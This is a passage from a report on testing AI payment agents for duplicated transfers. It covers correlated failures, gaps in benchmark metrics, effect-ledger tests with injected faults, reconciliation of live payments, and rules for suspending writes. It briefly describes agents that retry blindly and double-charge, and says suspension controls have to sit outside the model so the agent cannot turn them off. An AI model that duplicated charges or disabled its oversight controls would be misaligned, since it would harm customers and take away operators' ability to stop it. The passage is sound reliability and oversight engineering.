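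Butler and Finelli discuss the same mistake in systems that run several versions of a program and let them vote. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli also show that testing can easily miss this. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing will probably show no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would overstate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300.

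Doubt about the guarantee can outweigh everything else. Suppose a company is 99% sure that its bank honours keys correctly. If the bank doesn't, the agent duplicates 5.6 transfers in 10,000. Even if the agent duplicates none when the bank does honour them, the average rate is 5.6 in a million, nine times the limit. Simulating another million transfers would not reduce that 1% doubt. The company could reduce it by getting a written commitment from the bank and deliberately repeating a few transfers in the bank's test system.

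### What average success and pass^k leave out

Most agent benchmarks report average success, the share of tasks the agent completes. Some also report pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, or pass^k, the probability that all *k* succeed. If an agent completes 90% of runs and the runs are independent, pass@5 is 99.999% and pass^5 is 59%. Pass^k is more useful for someone who relies on an agent every day.

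None of these measures reliably detects duplicates, because each depends on how success is defined. Li's hidden retry layer hardly affected task completion, so pass^k based on completion would have stayed near 100% despite the added duplicates.

Repeated runs in a fault-free environment rarely test recovery. Suppose a job contains three writes and a tester runs it eight times. At one fault per 1,000 writes, the chance that any of the 24 writes hits a fault is 2.4%, so an agent that always pays twice after a timeout would almost certainly get a perfect score.

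Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, suggest a stricter version of pass^k, in which every run must also leave the correct lasting state and cause no collateral effects. A tester with an effect ledger can also require exactly-once success in all *k* runs, with a fault injected into each. The score would then show whether an agent recovers correctly in every run, but a small *k* still can't establish a rate of 1 in 20,000.

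### Four dimensions of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* replaces the single success score with twelve metrics in four groups. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues designed the metrics to be separate from accuracy, so an agent can be accurate but unreliable, or the reverse. An agent that duplicates actions could still score well in each group.

| Dimension | What the metrics measure | How duplicates could go unnoticed |
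|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether results, actions and costs stay the same across runs | The agent duplicates the same payment every time |
| Robustness | Accuracy with faults, changed formats or reworded instructions, relative to normal accuracy | Blind retries complete the task |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success | The grader counts a duplicated payment as a success |
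| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how badly | The record of the run shows only one payment |

The score for consistent outcomes is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Four successes in five runs give 0.36. An agent that double-booked on every run would therefore score 1, even if the grader counted duplicates as failures.

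The robustness score for faults is accuracy with faults divided by accuracy without them, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 76% scores 0.95. The score is a sensible measure of whether an agent can cope with a broken tool, but it rewards unsafe retries as well as safe ones.

Predictability metrics use the confidence ratings that agents give after finishing a job. One measures whether jobs rated at 80% succeed 80% of the time, and another measures whether successes get higher ratings than failures. The Brier score combines the two. A payment agent could instead rate its confidence that each effect happened exactly once, and the tester would check those ratings against the ledger.

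Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and GAIA, a set of general research tasks, running each task five times. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The models' confidence matched their success rates more closely over time, but on GAIA they did not get better at telling their successes from their failures. Most models scored near the maximum for handling faults, but their scores for handling reworded instructions varied widely.

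The near-perfect fault scores are weak evidence about duplicates because they depend only on accuracy. The benchmark is also small, since Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench after excluding 24 that contained errors. If *ρ* were 0.1, five runs of each task would count as about 93 independent runs, so even a perfect record would give an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate. The results also depend heavily on the grader. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, nearly all agents scored better on predictability and safety.

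They treat safety as a separate requirement and leave it out of the overall average. If an agent scored 0.8 on each of the other three dimensions, a fall in safety from 1.0 to 0.9 would lower a four-part average only from 0.85 to 0.825. The safety score can also hide a problem. It is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, where a medium violation has a severity of 0.5. An agent that made a medium violation in 1% of tasks would score 0.995. If each violation were a duplicate unrecoverable charge, the agent's error rate would be 200 times its limit. A target for payments should therefore state the allowed rate for each type of error.

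### A test plan

To test for duplicates, the test environment should record each effect in an effect ledger when it happens, including the time, amount, recipient and any key. The ledger should keep charges that are later refunded. The environment also has to keep running after the agent finishes. In LIMBO, requests still in progress complete at the end of each run, so the ledger includes a payment that takes effect after the agent reports success.

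Testers should check the ledger and grader before testing a model. Li did this with 31 tests, using scripted agents whose correct results were known. A script that always retried had to produce duplicates only where the first write had taken effect. One that checked before retrying had to fail only on late commits, and one that reused its key had to succeed everywhere. Any other result would have revealed a mistake in the test.

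A test should run each fault in two versions that show the agent the same timeout. In the first version the payment went through, and in the second it never ran. The agent passes only if both versions end with exactly one payment. An agent that always retries fails the first version, and one that always stops fails the second. An agent that ignores the evidence and retries at random passes both at most a quarter of the time. A third version, with the payment still in progress, tests whether the agent waits or reports that it is unsure when it should.

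Browser agents need their own test sessions, because existing duplicate rates come from agents that used tool calls. A tester can build a copy of a shop, connect it to a payment company's test system, and put the ledger behind the shop's server. The sessions should include a slow "Pay" button, an outdated screenshot, an expired login, a failed return to the shop from the bank's approval page, and a receipt that the agent reloads. The results should stay separate from those for tool calls, since a good combined average could hide a poor browser result.

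The test has to use the exact combination of model, instructions, harness and retry settings that customers will get. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence may no longer be valid after a change to any of these. A short set of tests with injected faults, such as the 108 runs described above, is small enough to repeat after every update.

### Checking live payments

Live use exposes an agent to real faults at their natural frequency and to large numbers of ordinary payments, which a test can't do. For small charges, the cost of learning this way is modest. If a company releases an agent to a few users and it makes 60,000 unrecoverable $200 charges, duplicating them at exactly the permitted rate, the expected loss is three duplicates, or $600. At 5.6 duplicates per 10,000 charges, the expected loss is about 34 duplicates, or $6,700.

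To count live duplicates, the company has to compare its own log of intended actions with the merchant's orders and the bank's charges. Each intended action needs an identifier that stays the same through every retry.

| Intended bookings in the log | Orders at the merchant | Charges at the bank | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | One | Booked exactly once |
| One | Two | Two | Duplicate booking |
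| One | One | Two | Double charge, or a temporary hold followed by the charge |
| One | None | One | Charge without a booking |
| One | None | None | Omission, or a payment still in progress |

The comparison should run the next day, while cancelling duplicates is still cheap, and again after the bank has settled all charges. Duplicates should still count if they are later refunded. The search must also cover other merchants, because an agent that lost track of its first booking may have made the second one elsewhere. Many shops won't share their records, but with the customer's permission the company can use order histories and confirmation emails instead.

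This process will miss some duplicates. The company can estimate how many by adding known duplicates to a copy of the records and counting how many the process finds. If it finds 80%, the company should divide its live count by 0.8.

The count also needs a denominator. Pan and colleagues stress that failure reports give a rate only if someone also records how much the system was used, for example in tool calls. For payments, the denominator should be the number of intended writes of each type. Dividing by the number of requests would make an agent that retries more appear to have a lower duplicate rate.

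Live failures also come in groups, which can make a trend look more certain than it is. Pan and colleagues studied records of test drivers taking over from self-driving cars in California. Waymo's takeovers per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 points. After the researchers allowed for the uneven spread of events, the standard error rose to 1.6 points, and they could no longer distinguish the fall from chance. A company needs to make the same correction for duplicates that cluster in outages before it claims that an update has reduced them.

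### When to suspend writes

A company can use a limit to decide when to stop an agent's charges by converting it into a monthly allowance of duplicates. If an agent makes 100,000 unrecoverable $200 charges a month and the limit is 1 duplicate in 20,000 charges, the allowance is five. At the fifth duplicate, the software stops new charges of that type for the rest of the month or until someone has found and fixed the cause.

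Chance alone will sometimes trigger this rule. If duplicates occur independently, an agent exactly at its limit will reach five duplicates in 56% of months. An agent at half the limit will reach five in 11% of months, and one at a tenth of the limit almost never will. Developers who want few interruptions therefore have to aim well below the limit.

The rule works quickly against a bad agent only if the counts arrive quickly. At 5.6 duplicates in 10,000, the agent would use up its allowance in under three days. If the bank's records took another week to arrive, the agent would make about 13 more duplicates in the meantime. So the company also needs faster warning signs from its own logs, such as two charges for the same intended action, a sudden rise in timeouts, or retries without the original key.

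For rare and expensive actions, an allowance based on duplicates is useless. If an agent makes 100 transfers of $20,000 a month and the limit is one duplicate in 1.6 million transfers, a single duplicate would use up more than 1,300 years of allowance. The software should suspend transfers after the first duplicate, and preferably after the first unjustified retry, before any money has moved twice.

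Suspending an agent can leave necessary actions undone, so the response should depend on the risk. Pan and colleagues describe a range of responses, including extra logging, human confirmation, blocking an action and isolating the system. A company could require approval for every retry once half the allowance is used up, and suspend only writes without keys when all of it is used up. The agent should still be able to read pages, check uncertain payments and cancel confirmed duplicates. Payments with a deadline, such as an exam fee, should go to a person immediately. The control that enforces these rules must run outside the model so that the agent can't switch it off.

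A company needs new evidence before it restarts a suspended agent. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, and that only a long period without failures can rule this out. The company should first reproduce the original failure in a test, show that the fix prevents it, and repeat the full set of faulted runs. It can then release the new version to a small group of users and start counting clean payments again from zero.
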